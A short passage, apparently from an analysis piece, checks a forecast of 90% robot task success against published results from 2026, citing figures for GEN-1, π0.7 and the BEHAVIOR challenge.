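By mid-November 2026, the published results did not support the forecast. Robots had succeeded more than 90% of the time on selected tasks after training for them, and GEN-1 was fast at some of those. On new tasks, π0.7 succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. In the BEHAVIOR challenge, where simulation removes many physical difficulties, the second-placed entry completed 41% of its attempts at household tasks. In July, Google still said its humanoids needed to move faster. Rintamaki wrote only that 90% was possible, so he wasn't strictly wrong, but to meet his standard, a robot would have to do far better on tasks its developers had not chosen.
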